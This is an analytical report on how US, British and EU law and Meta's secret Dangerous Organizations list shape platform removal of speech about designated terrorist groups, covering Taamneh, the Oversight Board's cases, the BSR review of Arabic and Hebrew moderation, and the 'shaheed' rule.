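Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most civil suits over what users post, because courts may not treat a platform as "the publisher or speaker" of someone else's words. It does not protect them from federal prosecution. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union pointed this out in 2012, when Hamas had a Twitter account. The lawyer thought one could argue that merely hosting the account was material support, and said this "should frighten the daylights out of all of us".

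Relatives of people killed in attacks have sued platforms anyway, under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets US nationals claim damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. In 2017 an Islamic State gunman murdered 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google in the case that became *Twitter v. Taamneh*. They alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State was using their services, had recommended its posts to likely sympathisers and had earned advertising money from those posts.

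The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in May 2023. According to Justia's summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the allegations rested mainly on "passive nonfeasance", or failing to act. The family had not alleged that the gunman planned the attack on the platforms or that the companies gave Islamic State special treatment. They also could not identify any duty requiring a communications service to drop customers after discovering that those customers used it for illicit purposes. If the companies were not liable for Islamic State's own posts, a suit over a stranger's praise of the group would have very little chance of success.

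The family also alleged that Google had approved Islamic State videos for YouTube's revenue-sharing scheme. This part of the claim failed on the narrower ground that the complaint didn't specify the sums involved, the number of accounts or the content of the videos, so a plaintiff with payment records might do better.

On the same day, the Court sent a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, back to the lower court without deciding the scope of Section 230. Howe (2023), in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*, took this as a hint that *Gonzalez* was also unlikely to survive. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 did not protect them. Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion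 in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit over the white supremacist murders at a church in Charleston. Neither case involved a listed group or a duty to remove praise.

Douek warns against relying too heavily on *Taamneh*. The companies won that case largely because nobody showed that they meant to help Islamic State, and the crime of material support does not require that intention. The warning is sound when it comes to letting listed groups hold accounts, but it has little force for praise, because *Holder* gives a separate reason why independent speech falls outside the crime.

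### Facebook's "legal obligation"

The Intercept published Facebook's internal list in October 2021. Brian Fishman, then head of the company's policy on dangerous organisations, defended the list, saying the company "has a legal obligation to follow U.S ..." as terrorists or otherwise under sanctions.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, argued in Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* that US law does not require platforms to remove praise of people and groups that the government has listed. It said that a service counts as material support only if the provider coordinates with the group or acts at its direction, and that offering a website to billions of people does neither. Facebook's list also included hundreds of names that the US government had never listed, so a US listing could not explain the rule against praising them.

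Taken literally, the two positions hardly conflict. Fishman was describing an obligation concerning listed entities, while the Brennan Center was writing about what other people say about them. A company might have to close Hamas's account and still be free to host a student's praise of Hamas. But Facebook used the obligation to defend a policy that covered both the accounts and the praise. It had also cited sanctions law in 2020 to justify removing posts that praised Soleimani.

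Meta's later conduct supports the Brennan Center's position on praise. The company loosened its ban in December 2023, although Congress had not changed the law. In 2024 it restored the Malaysian prime minister's condolences for Haniyeh, who had been named on the SDGT list, on the grounds that they were newsworthy. A company cannot exempt newsworthy posts from a criminal statute. Meta could answer that the law creates a risk rather than a clear duty, and that it accepted the risk for a head of government. In that case, the obligation Meta cites would be its own decision about how much legal risk to take.

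The Brennan Center was too confident about accounts held by listed groups. It thought platforms were unlikely to be liable even for these, because Twitter had Taliban officials among its users and had hosted Hamas and Hezbollah for years without being charged. But future prosecutors may choose to bring charges where earlier ones did not. David Cole, who argued *Holder* for the human rights groups, wrote in 2012 that the ruling raised the possibility of convicting a platform for letting an FTO keep an account. A company could reasonably close such accounts on legal advice alone.

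Facebook had reasons besides the law to remove praise of listed groups. Fishman told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, in *A View from the CT Foxhole*, that "there is no place for terrorism on Facebook", which describes what the company wanted to be. When he explained to The Intercept why the list was secret, "limiting legal risks" was only one of his reasons. This is a respectable case for a strict policy, but it rests mostly on the company's own judgement, which the company can fairly be asked to defend.

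The Oversight Board's founding rules bar it from hearing a case if restoring the post could expose Meta to criminal liability or adverse action by a government. As the Brennan Center pointed out, this lets Meta use its private reading of the law to decide what outsiders may review. In 2022, consultants Meta had hired to study the company's effects in Israel and Palestine recommended that it publish its understanding of the material support law. Meta declined, saying that "we do not direct or fund legal guidance for other companies". The Board has still taken some cases involving listed groups. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham was still an SDGT when the Board told Meta to restore the two Syrian posts.

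### British and European laws that do reach users' speech

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to invite support for a proscribed organisation. Since 2019, it has also been a crime to express an opinion or belief "supportive" of such an organisation while reckless about whether the audience will be encouraged to support it. The speaker doesn't have to be in touch with the group or want anyone to join. The maximum sentence is 14 years. A separate 2006 law criminalises glorifying terrorism in a way that invites imitation.

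The imaginary patient who thanked the Northern Front's clinic for treating her mother would be safe from prosecution in the United States. If Britain had proscribed the group, her legal position would depend on two questions that a court could take days to decide: whether her sentence supports the group or just reports what happened to her, and whether she considered its effect on readers.

Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to run systems that limit users' exposure to posts that amount to terrorism offences, and to take those posts down swiftly once they know of them. A post counts as criminal if the platform has "reasonable grounds to infer" every element of an offence, including the poster's state of mind. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ten percent of Meta's 2024 revenue was about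 $16 billion. These duties cover offences involving any group the Home Secretary has proscribed, and from July 2025 those groups included Palestine Action.

The EU's regulation on terrorist content has applied since June 2022 and works through individual orders. An authority in any member state can order a platform to remove an item or block it throughout the EU, and the platform has one hour to comply. A company that systematically fails to comply risks a fine of up to 4% of its global turnover. After the post is down, the company or the user can go to court, and an authority in the country where the company has its main European base may review an order from another member state within 72 hours.

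The EU definition is narrower than the British one. It covers threats, bomb-making instructions, appeals to join a terrorist group, and material that creates a danger of attacks by advocating them, "such as by the glorification of terrorist acts". Journalism, education, research and art are exempt. The regulation doesn't rely on the EU terrorist list, because it defines a terrorist group by what the group does.

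| What the platform does | United States | Britain | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a listed group an account | Unsettled; could be material support if the group is an FTO | The group's posts will often be criminal, so the platform must remove them | No ban on the account itself; authorities can order single items down |
| Carries its messages, posted by others | Probably lawful if the user acts alone | Must remove those that invite support or encourage terrorism | Must remove those that incite or recruit, on an order |
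| Lets others praise it | Lawful unless the praise amounts to incitement or another crime | Must remove praise that is criminally "supportive" | Must remove praise that advocates attacks, on an order |

The European Commission had counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, about a year and a half after the regulation took effect. Meta removed 19 million pieces of terrorism content in a single quarter of 2024. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is European and the second is global, and the threat of an order may prompt some voluntary removals. Still, companies remove most of this content under their own rules, and government orders account for a tiny part of the total.

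Other governments also use their own lists to make demands of platforms. In early 2018, as Turkish troops attacked Kurdish forces in northern Syria, Turkey told Facebook to block the page of the People's Protection Units (YPG), a Kurdish militia that it regards as part of the PKK. The United States had not listed the YPG and had armed it to fight Islamic State. Facebook blocked the page for users in Turkey and left it up everywhere else. Emails that ProPublica published in 2021 show that executives feared Turkey would otherwise shut off the whole service. Facebook defended the decision, saying it had followed its policy on government requests.

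Turkey's designation therefore changed what people in Turkey could see, whereas an American designation changes what people may post worldwide, because Meta has written the US lists into its global rules. Douek notes that platforms generally prefer one set of rules because it is technically and commercially simpler. But US law does not require Meta to base a worldwide rule about praise on the US lists.

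### Why companies remove more than the law asks

Platforms face almost all the penalties for leaving posts up, not for removing them. A company that leaves up something a prosecutor later calls material support faces a serious criminal charge and terrible publicity, but if it wrongly deletes lawful praise, it loses only a post worth almost nothing to it. The user can't sue the platform under the First Amendment, which restrains governments, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's own moderation as protected expression. Suing the government is no easier when no official ordered the removal. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) also made it hard to sue over informal pressure when a platform has its own reasons to moderate.

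Zoom was unusually frank about this calculation. In 2020 it cancelled university events with Leila Khaled, who hijacked an airliner in 1969 for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, an FTO. Zoom's representatives later admitted that "the current state of the law is not horribly clear" and that the company would be liable only under an aggressive reading. Facebook and YouTube removed a livestream of one of the events but cited their own rules, so outsiders can't tell how much the law influenced the decision.

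Douek finds further evidence in the fact that even companies that advertise their tolerance, such as X, Telegram, Rumble and Truth Social, have rules against terrorist groups. Truth Social says in its guidelines that the law requires it to exclude content posted by or for such groups. Douek concludes that these companies must all believe the law requires removal. That is plausible for the groups' accounts but less convincing for praise, since several of these rules mainly cover the groups' own activity, and a company that tolerates almost anything else may still find Islamic State repellent or bad for business.

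Political pressure partly explains why platforms began to restrict more speech. In 2008 Senator Joe Lieberman asked YouTube to remove every video that mentioned or featured Islamic terrorist organisations. YouTube refused, citing "everyone's right to express unpopular points of view". Material support had already been a crime for 12 years. In 2010 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Holder* that independent speech was legal, yet the platforms later restricted more of it. By 2016, according to the Brennan Center, Facebook and Twitter were publicising how many Islamic State accounts and posts they had removed.

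Broad rules are also easier to apply. A moderator or a program can quickly check a name against a list, but cannot find out whether a user in Beirut is taking instructions from Hezbollah. After an attack, when the number of posts surges, companies sometimes let their software remove material on weaker evidence than usual. They accept that this will take down more posts that break no rules, because they expect more trouble from the violations they would otherwise miss.

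Congress or the Justice Department could end much of the uncertainty by stating that hosting independent speech is not material support. Douek doubts that either the government or the companies want this. The government gets more speech removed than it could lawfully order, without having to defend an order in court, and the companies can say the law requires removals they chose to make. Douek proposes that courts hold the statute unconstitutional as applied to platforms, much as the Supreme Court in 1959 struck down a California law that made booksellers liable for obscene books they had not read. The bookseller could challenge that law by appealing a conviction, but no platform has yet been charged, so no court has had to decide the question.

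## Whose names are on Meta's list, and whose speech is removed?

Alleged foreign terrorists made up more than half of Facebook's internal list when a copy leaked in 2021, and most of them were from the Middle East and South Asia. There is good evidence that the company, now Meta, has also wrongly removed many posts by Arabic speakers and by supporters of the Palestinians. It is much harder to say how often this happens, or whether Meta makes more mistakes with these users than with others, because the figures needed to tell are only partly public.

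### The list that leaked in 2021

In October 2021, The Intercept published a snapshot of Facebook's list, which then named over 4,000 people and groups. Facebook had sorted them into terrorism, hate, crime, "militarized social movements" (mostly American right-wing militias) and "violent non-state actors" (mostly rebels who fought governments). It divided these categories among the three tiers it used at the time, and terrorism made up 70% of Tier 1. Nearly 1,000 entries came from the US government's Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT) list, including an Iranian tractor maker that Facebook placed in the same tier as al-Shabab. For other names, Facebook cited private services that track extremists.

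Some entries are hard to connect with any danger. Facebook listed airlines, television stations, a video game studio, an Iranian medical university that was working on a Covid-19 vaccine, and Mudassir Rashid Parray, a Kashmiri child soldier who died at 14. Other entries are easier to explain. The list had over 200 musical acts, and neo-Nazis have long recruited through music. It also included Joseph Goebbels and Benito Mussolini, whose admirers can still hurt people.

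Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, who reviewed the material for The Intercept, saw two systems in it, with "the heaviest penalties applied to heavily Muslim regions and communities". Her main evidence was that Facebook had put several hundred mostly white militias in Tier 3, where users could discuss them freely, although they seemed to her much like the hate groups in Tier 1. US intelligence officials had that year named such militias among the most lethal domestic threats. Ángel Díaz, a law professor, suspected that Facebook had created the militia category to avoid restricting the speech of people with political power. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected to using American lists at all. She argued that a global platform that adopts them reproduces American power over people who already have little power.

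Facebook denied that it had treated the American right leniently. A spokesperson said that the company assigned groups to tiers based on their behaviour, and pointed to American groups in Tier 1, such as Atomwaffen Division (listed as terrorists) and the Proud Boys (listed as a hate group). Facebook had banned more than 250 white supremacist groups, while the UN, the EU and five Western governments had together listed only 13. It had also listed about 900 militia groups, under a category it created in 2020 because its older categories didn't cover them. This defence is stronger than the critics allowed, because the FTO list covers only foreign groups, and a company that merely copied it would have listed no American militias.

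Neither The Intercept nor Facebook compared its numbers with a measure of violence, so the numbers can't show whether the list was biased. The Intercept counted only a few dozen terrorist groups based in North America or Western Europe, out of more than a thousand. But most deaths from terrorism in the 2010s occurred in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa, so a neutral list would also have contained far more groups from those regions. We can't tell how many more from a count of names. Facebook's comparison of 250 groups with 13 has the same weakness. It shows that the company went further than governments against white supremacists, but the company may have gone further still against everyone else.

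Counting names is also misleading because the US Treasury's sanctions list an armed group's financiers and front companies individually, so each becomes an entry, while no government office does this for a militia in Michigan. A fairer test would take groups with similar records of attacking civilians and check whether Facebook had put them in the same tier. Patel's comparison of militias with hate groups came closer to this test, but it relied on how similar the groups seemed rather than on a count of attacks.

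The tractor maker's entry alone shows that something other than violence could put a name on the list. The list doesn't show how much speech each name affects. Hardly anyone needs to discuss an Iranian front company. But Hamas governed Gaza's roughly two million people, the Taliban were taking over Afghanistan, and Hezbollah had seats in Lebanon's parliament. EFF pointed out that Lebanese users had to be careful not to seem to support one of their country's political parties, and that Afghans looking for government services might not find them online. A handful of names like these probably accounts for more removed speech than thousands of others combined.

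### Why Meta keeps the list secret

Meta says it keeps its list secret to protect security, limit legal risk and stop people from evading its rules. Its security concerns include the safety of its employees, though in 2021 it gave The Intercept no information about any specific threat to them.

The fear of lawsuits has some basis. Facebook closed the accounts of CasaPound, an Italian neo-fascist movement, and in 2019 a court in Rome ordered it to reopen them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the court reasoned that holding CasaPound responsible for violence by its members that its page had never discussed would amount to strict liability. Facebook could remove posts showing a Celtic cross, but those posts did not justify closing the account. Facebook appealed, and ANSA's *Facebook appeals agst CasaPound reactivation* (2019) quotes a spokesman citing "concrete evidence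 that CasaPound committed organised hatred". CasaPound could sue without a published list because it could see that its pages were gone. Secrecy does more to protect the company from lawsuits by people who have no account, and who might never learn that Facebook considers them dangerous unless it published the list.

These reasons for secrecy are weak for the names that Facebook copied from US government lists, because the State Department and the Treasury publish those names and the listed parties can look themselves up. The case for secrecy is stronger for the names Facebook chose itself. A cartel or militia that found itself on Facebook's own list might well blame the company's local staff, and a group that learnt it had so far escaped notice would know to be careful.

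Meta's secrecy about its list harms users. After a dispute over a post about the al-Qassam Brigades, Hamas's military wing, The Intercept searched the leaked list and reported that the Brigades were not on it. The Oversight Board's decision in the same case describes both the Brigades and their spokesman as designated. Facebook may have covered them through its entry for Hamas. Reporters who had the list could not work out whether the rule applied, so an ordinary user could not have done so either.

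The Oversight Board first asked Facebook to publish the list, or at least some examples from it, in *Nazi quote* (January 2021). A user had compared Donald Trump's presidency with Nazi rule by posting a line about appealing to emotion over intellect, wrongly attributed to Goebbels. Friends who commented seem to have understood the comparison. But Facebook looked only at the post itself and removed it, because it treated any quotation from a designated person as support unless the user explained otherwise. It had not told the public about this rule or that Goebbels was on the list. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post.

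Meta replied in *Case on a Nazi quote* that it first had to be confident that publication would not put employees at risk or help people evade the rules. The Oversight Board repeated the request several times that year, and its tracker of recommendations now records this one as "declined after feasibility assessment". In 2024 Meta promised to add links to the public US lists, but it had not done so by October 2025. Those links would cover only names that are already public, for which secrecy offers the least protection.

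### The exception that went missing

Facebook also kept some of its exceptions secret, and the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* describes how it lost track of one. Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the PKK, has been in a Turkish island prison since 1999, and international bodies have criticised his long solitary confinement. Partly because of that criticism, Facebook wrote guidance in 2017 that let users discuss the prison conditions of designated people. It failed to carry the guidance over when it moved to a new review system in 2018.

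In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan with the words "y'all ready for this conversation" and urged people to talk about ending his isolation. The post did not mention the PKK or ask for Öcalan's release. Facebook's software flagged it, a moderator removed it as a call to support a terrorist, and a second moderator agreed. Facebook found its missing guidance only when it had to prepare an explanation for the Board. It then restored the post, about ten weeks after removing it.

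Facebook told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to count the other posts it had removed in those three years. The Board thought that secrecy had made the mistake last longer. This seems right, since some Kurdish user would surely have quoted the exception in an appeal long before 2021 if it had been in the public rules. The mistake may also have kept affecting moderation after it was corrected, because moderators' decisions help to train the software that looks for violations. The Board therefore told Facebook to check whether its systems had learnt from the wrongful removals. It also asked for error rates under the ban on praise and support, broken down by region and language.

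### One word about an ultimatum

On May 10, 2021, Israeli forces raided the al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. The al-Qassam Brigades gave them until 6 p.m. to leave the mosque and Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood where Palestinian families faced eviction. Al Jazeera posted the ultimatum on its Arabic Facebook page. A user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared the post, adding only the word "Ooh".

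The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* describes failures at almost every stage of what followed. Another user reported the post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it. The Egyptian user appealed, but a routing error sent the appeal to a moderator in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic. That moderator had to use a machine translation and upheld the removal. Facebook barred the user from posting for three days, and from livestreaming and advertising for 30. Al Jazeera's original post, with the same threat and photograph of masked fighters, stayed up the whole time. Unlike the user, Al Jazeera belonged to a programme that gave prominent accounts an extra check before removal.

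Facebook reversed its decision once the Board took the case. It could not explain why two moderators had found a violation, because it did not require them to record their reasons. The Board had some sympathy for the moderators. The rules then in force required a user who shared a terrorist group's statement to make a neutral purpose explicit, and this user's comment, "Ooh", hardly did so. A few Board members also worried that Al Jazeera had passed on the threat with little context. But the threat had been widely reported, so removing one user's copy protected nobody, and people in the region had an obvious interest in knowing about the approaching deadline, after which rockets were fired.

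The Board had received complaints that Facebook was removing too much Palestinian speech, and others that it was leaving up incitement against Israelis. The Board asked Facebook whether Israel had requested removals during the conflict. Facebook said it had received no valid legal request about this post, but declined to say more. The Board then recommended an independent review of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew.

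### What BSR found in Arabic and Hebrew

Meta announced in *Oversight Board Selects a case related to an Al Jazeera post* that it had given the job to BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, and would publish the results in early 2022. They did not appear until that September. BSR examined only the May 2021 crisis. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected on all sides, read internal documents, reviewed individual removals, and used Meta's data on enforcement in both languages.

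| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Software to detect hostile speech | In use, but probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic | None at the time |
| Posts flagged before any user reported them | Significantly more often | Less often |
| Main error BSR found | Removing posts that broke no rule | Leaving up posts that did |
| Errors in the other direction | Some incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas stayed up | Some Israelis lost posts and account features wrongly |
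| Moderators | Too few, and not always familiar with the dialect | Too few, after departures in the weeks before |

BSR's main finding is that Arabic speakers had more posts wrongly removed per user than Hebrew speakers did. This doesn't establish that Meta's moderators were less accurate in Arabic, because if Meta checks far more posts in one language, it will make more mistakes in that language even with equal accuracy. BSR had no data on how many posts in each language broke the rules, and it wrote that there was no established "ground truth" for how much Meta ought to remove in Israel and Palestine. It also judged Meta's data too unreliable for detailed publication, so the report contains no error rates. The number of wrongful removals still matters to Palestinian users, because software that constantly checks their posts can wrongly remove many of them even if its error rate is low.

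BSR found what it called unintentional bias at Meta, in which a rule that looks neutral affects some people more than others, but no sign that anyone there had meant to disadvantage Palestinians. It traced part of the bias to the government lists, writing that legal designations around the world focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. BSR did not measure the designations against a record of violence either, so "disproportionately" is open to the same objection as the critics' counts. Its narrower point avoids that objection and holds whatever one thinks of Hamas. Because Gaza's government was a designated organisation and Israel's was not, a user in Gaza who praised the local authorities for something harmless could break Meta's rules and face a severe penalty, while an Israeli who did the same could not.

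The blocking of the hashtag #AlAqsa was the most direct case of a government list leading to a mistake. An employee of a Meta contractor was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Such additions didn't need approval from anyone at Meta. Instagram then hid posts about one of the holiest sites in Islam from its search results while the police raid there was in the news.

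BSR also criticised Meta for failing Israelis and Jews. Meta could not say whether antisemitic posts had increased, because it did not record whom hateful posts attacked. Far-right Israelis had reportedly used WhatsApp to organise attacks on both Arabs and Jews. Some organisations BSR consulted complained that Meta's list lacked known Israeli extremist groups. BSR agreed that leaving them out might amount to discrimination, but added that nobody should expect equal numbers from each side.

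### What Meta did about it

Lawfare reported that Meta rejected only one of BSR's 21 recommendations outright, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to platforms. In its first progress report, Meta (2023) said that it had introduced software to detect hostile speech in Hebrew, that it now required its own experts to approve new blocked terms, and that it knew of no comparable error since. BSR had also asked Meta to assess how accurately it enforced the DOI policy in Arabic, and Meta answered that it already did this but gave no results.

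The final report came in December 2025. Meta (2025) counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it was already carrying out before BSR's review. The most useful change is probably a system launched in November 2024 that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect. It addresses the kind of mistake that sent the Egyptian user's appeal to someone who could not read it. Meta expects the system to reduce errors but does not say whether it has done so.

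Meta dropped two other projects because it had higher priorities. One would have told users more precisely how a post broke the rules. The other would have tracked hateful posts by target, so Meta still can't answer the question about antisemitism that BSR raised. In a third project, Meta promised in 2021 to publish how often governments ask it to remove posts under its own rules, but four years later it was still building the system to count these requests. The delay matters because users can't see any sign of such requests. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) cites press reports that Israeli prosecutors sent platforms 9,500 of them in the first weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Nearly 60% went to Meta, and the platforms together reportedly complied with 94%.

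Actual error rates for Arabic come from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took from Facebook in 2021. The Associated Press described them in *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, a story carried by MPR News. According to one document, moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. This figure is often repeated, but it cannot apply to all harmless Arabic posts, because nobody would have kept using Facebook in Arabic if it had removed three quarters of them. The figure more likely describes some set of posts already under suspicion, but the Associated Press does not say which.

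Facebook concluded that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were wrong. People appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate for all removals must have been lower, perhaps much lower. Still, another document says "we were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic". These findings predate the war of May 2021 and the new routing system. Meta's worldwide precision figures for 2026 don't show whether Arabic removals are now as accurate as those in other languages.

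### A thousand cases from the Gaza war

After the October 2023 attack, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch posted an appeal in English, Arabic and Hebrew on Instagram, X and TikTok. It asked anyone who had lost posts or account features over Israel or Palestine to write in, whatever their views. By November 28 it had 1,285 reports. Its researchers checked the screenshots and notices, excluded cases that they could not verify or that might involve incitement, and kept 1,050 from more than 60 countries. Meta had restricted peaceful support for the Palestinians in 1,049 of these cases and removed support for Israel in one.

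The ratio of 1,049 to 1 is the most striking result but deserves the least weight. The people who answered had seen the appeal or heard of it from friends, and trusted Human Rights Watch enough to send it their details. Human Rights Watch accuses Israel of apartheid, in this report and others, so an Israeli who had lost a post may have preferred to complain elsewhere. The researchers also kept only cases in which they thought Meta was wrong, and did not study posts that Meta left up. Such a sample can't provide an error rate or show whether Meta treated one side worse. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution, and that Meta leaves up a great deal of pro-Palestinian speech.

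The sample is good evidence of the kinds of mistake Meta repeatedly made. In hundreds of cases, Meta removed content for a neutral mention of Hamas. Instagram took down a repost from a Turkish broadcaster in which Gaza's health ministry said that Israeli forces had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate. Human Rights Watch presumes that the reason was the ministry's connection with Hamas. Over a hundred screenshots showed that Meta had removed reposted news reports about hostage videos released by Hamas and Islamic Jihad. These cases are harder to judge because the videos humiliate the hostages, and Meta soon allowed people to share the videos to condemn the kidnappings or raise awareness. More than 300 users found that they could not appeal.

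Terrorist lists and poor Arabic moderation software don't fully explain these removals. Most of the posts were in English, so better handling of Arabic dialects would not have prevented their removal. Meta most often cited its rule against spam, which it applied to comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now". That rule doesn't depend on government lists, so a large share of these users would still have lost their comments if Meta had stopped using the lists.

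### Oromo users in Ethiopia

Most of the research concerns Palestinians, but others complain too. The leaked list included the Oromo Liberation Army, which is fighting Ethiopia's government. Others accuse the group of massacring Amhara civilians, which it denies. The Oromo are Ethiopia's largest ethnic group and have long felt shut out of power. Global Voices' *Facebook's 'Dangerous Individuals and Organizations' list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* reports users' complaints that they cannot even mention the group's name, and that Facebook silences activists who have no connection with it. An Oromo advocacy organisation claimed that the activists were really silenced for criticising the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed.

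Nobody quoted there gives a count, so the scale is unknown. If the complaints are accurate, moderators were going beyond Facebook's own rules, since the group's tier allowed users to praise it for anything non-violent. Global Voices also asks why Facebook singled out this group when there was stronger evidence of atrocities by the parties to the war in Tigray, in the north of the country. This may partly be because the category covered only non-state groups, which excluded government armies, but that does not explain why the Tigrayan forces fighting the government were not listed.

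This comparison is closer to a proper test of bias than any count of Muslim and non-Muslim names, because it compares the actions of armed groups in the same country. Facebook apparently made its own decision to list the Oromo Liberation Army, rather than following the US government. It had classed the group with rebels, outside the terrorism category, which it had filled largely from US sanctions.

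## What did the Oversight Board decide about the word "shaheed"?

In March 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to stop removing posts simply because they called a designated person "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Until then Meta had treated the word as praise whenever it referred to such a person, even in a news report. Meta accepted the advice in July 2024 and had rewritten its moderators' instructions by October. It has been much slower to tell its users. The only published measurement of the change is of little help in judging its effect.

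### What the word means

"Shaheed" is related to the Arabic for bearing witness. Muslims use it for someone who dies while performing a religious duty. Many communities also use it for soldiers killed in war, for victims of an air strike or a natural disaster, or for anyone who dies unexpectedly. It is a first name and, in some regions, a surname. Persian, Urdu and many other languages have borrowed it. The Oversight Board's March 2024 opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, notes that New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the worshippers murdered at the Christchurch mosques.

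Armed groups use the same word to praise members who die while killing others. In its request for the Board's advice, Meta (2023) reported hearing from experts that people generally think well of anyone called shaheed, but that in some places the word has become so routine that it no longer expresses praise. Reporters in Pakistan use it for dead militants whose ideology they reject, in a sense closer to "the late" than to "the heroic".

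### How Meta came to ban it

Meta based its rule on the English word "martyr". Calling someone a martyr in English usually implies that they died for a good cause, so Meta treated the word as praise when it referred to a designated person. It then presumed that "shaheed" always meant "martyr". Its public rules gave the example "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr", about the American who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and the Arabic version used "shaheed" in the same sentence. Meta conceded in its request that English has no direct equivalent for "shaheed", but its moderators still had to apply the presumption.

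Meta withdrew its usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation from any post that used "shaheed", and never disclosed this in its public rules. News organisations could still quote somebody else calling a dead man shaheed, but could not use the word in their own voice. The phrase "blanket ban", which the Board uses throughout, leaves out this exception. It was a narrow one, and by the Board's account Meta would have removed an ordinary user's photograph of a protest if the placards called a designated person shaheed and the caption didn't explain what the protest was about.

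Each removal brought a severe strike. Meta restricts pages after fewer strikes than personal accounts, so under the rule, news outlets and other widely followed pages faced a greater risk of restriction than most people did.

Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It explained in a footnote that this was the impression of its policy experts and reviewers, and that it had not run a statistical analysis. It did analyse content reviewed between November 18, 2021 and January 18, 2022, and found that the word was the largest single category of removals under the DOI policy. Meta published no number for either claim.

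Later accounts were less cautious. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states as fact that "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word. When Meta accepted the Board's advice, the Board announced that the ban had caused "millions of users" to lose content unfairly, but gave no source for the figure. The finding about the DOI policy shows that the rule mattered a great deal, but nobody outside Meta knows how many posts it removed.

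### How the US lists set the rule's reach

Meta wrote the rule about the word, but the US government largely decided whom it covered. The ban applied to everyone in Tier 1, which includes everyone on the US terrorist and kingpin lists. It also covered members of listed organisations whom no government had listed by name, and the killers in attacks that Meta itself had designated. The Oversight Board suggested that readers who wanted to see how far the ban extended could start with the US lists.

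Listing a single group, such as the IRGC, could extend Meta's rule to many more people. Iran has named streets after many of the soldiers who died in its war with Iraq in the 1980s, including IRGC members, and uses "shahid", the Persian form of the word, for them on the signs. If Meta applied its rule as the Board describes it, then after the United States listed the IRGC in 2019, an Iranian family could not use the customary word on Facebook for a son who had died in that force more than 30 years earlier, although an Iraqi family whose son had died on the other side could. Meta has not published how often it removed such posts.

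### Three options and six signals

Meta began to reconsider the rule in the spring of 2020 and consulted 44 outside people and organisations, among them linguists, scholars of Islam, counterterrorism experts and journalists. They disagreed on whether calling a designated person "shaheed" affects violence, and Meta had no concrete data of its own. Its staff worked out two alternatives that they thought moderators could apply, but could not agree on either, so the ban stayed in place. On February 8, 2023, Meta put three options to the Board.

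The first option was to keep the ban. Under the second, Meta would allow the word only in a recognised context, such as news reporting, academic debate or condemnation, and only if the post contained no other praise and no "signal of violence". Under the third, Meta would allow it in any context unless the post contained other praise or a signal of violence.

The third option allowed the most speech, and Meta expected it to be easier to run than the second. Under the second option, moderators would have to decide what kind of discussion a post belonged to before looking for anything harmful in it, and Meta admitted that such exceptions were already difficult for its moderators and software to apply. Under the third, they could ignore the word and look at the rest of the post. The second option, the middle course, was therefore the most likely to produce mistakes.

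Meta took its six signals of violence from the internal guidance for a separate policy on incitement. The Board kept two of them, narrowed one and dropped the rest.

| Signal that Meta proposed | What the Board decided | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of a weapon | Keep | Makes it likelier that the post contributes to harm |
| A stated intention to use or carry a weapon, or a call for others to do so | Keep | Makes it likelier that the post contributes to harm |
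| A reference to a known real incident of violence | Narrow to events that Meta has designated, such as terrorist attacks | Covers too much violence that has nothing to do with designated people |
| Military language | Drop | Too broad |
| A reference to arson, looting or other destruction of property | Drop | Too broad |
| A threat, call to action or other advocacy of violence against people | Drop | Meta's policy on incitement already bans it |

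The incitement policy uses signals like these for places and times where violence may be imminent, such as a polling station or a protest. The Board thought it excessive to apply all six signals to every mention of a dead person anywhere in the world. A war correspondent, for example, can hardly report a commander's death without military language.

### The Board's test

The Board judged Meta's rule by a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. A state that restricts speech must meet three requirements. People must be able to find and understand the rule (legality). The rule must serve a purpose the treaty recognises, such as protecting other people's rights or national security (legitimate aim). And it must restrict speech no more than that purpose requires (necessity and proportionality).

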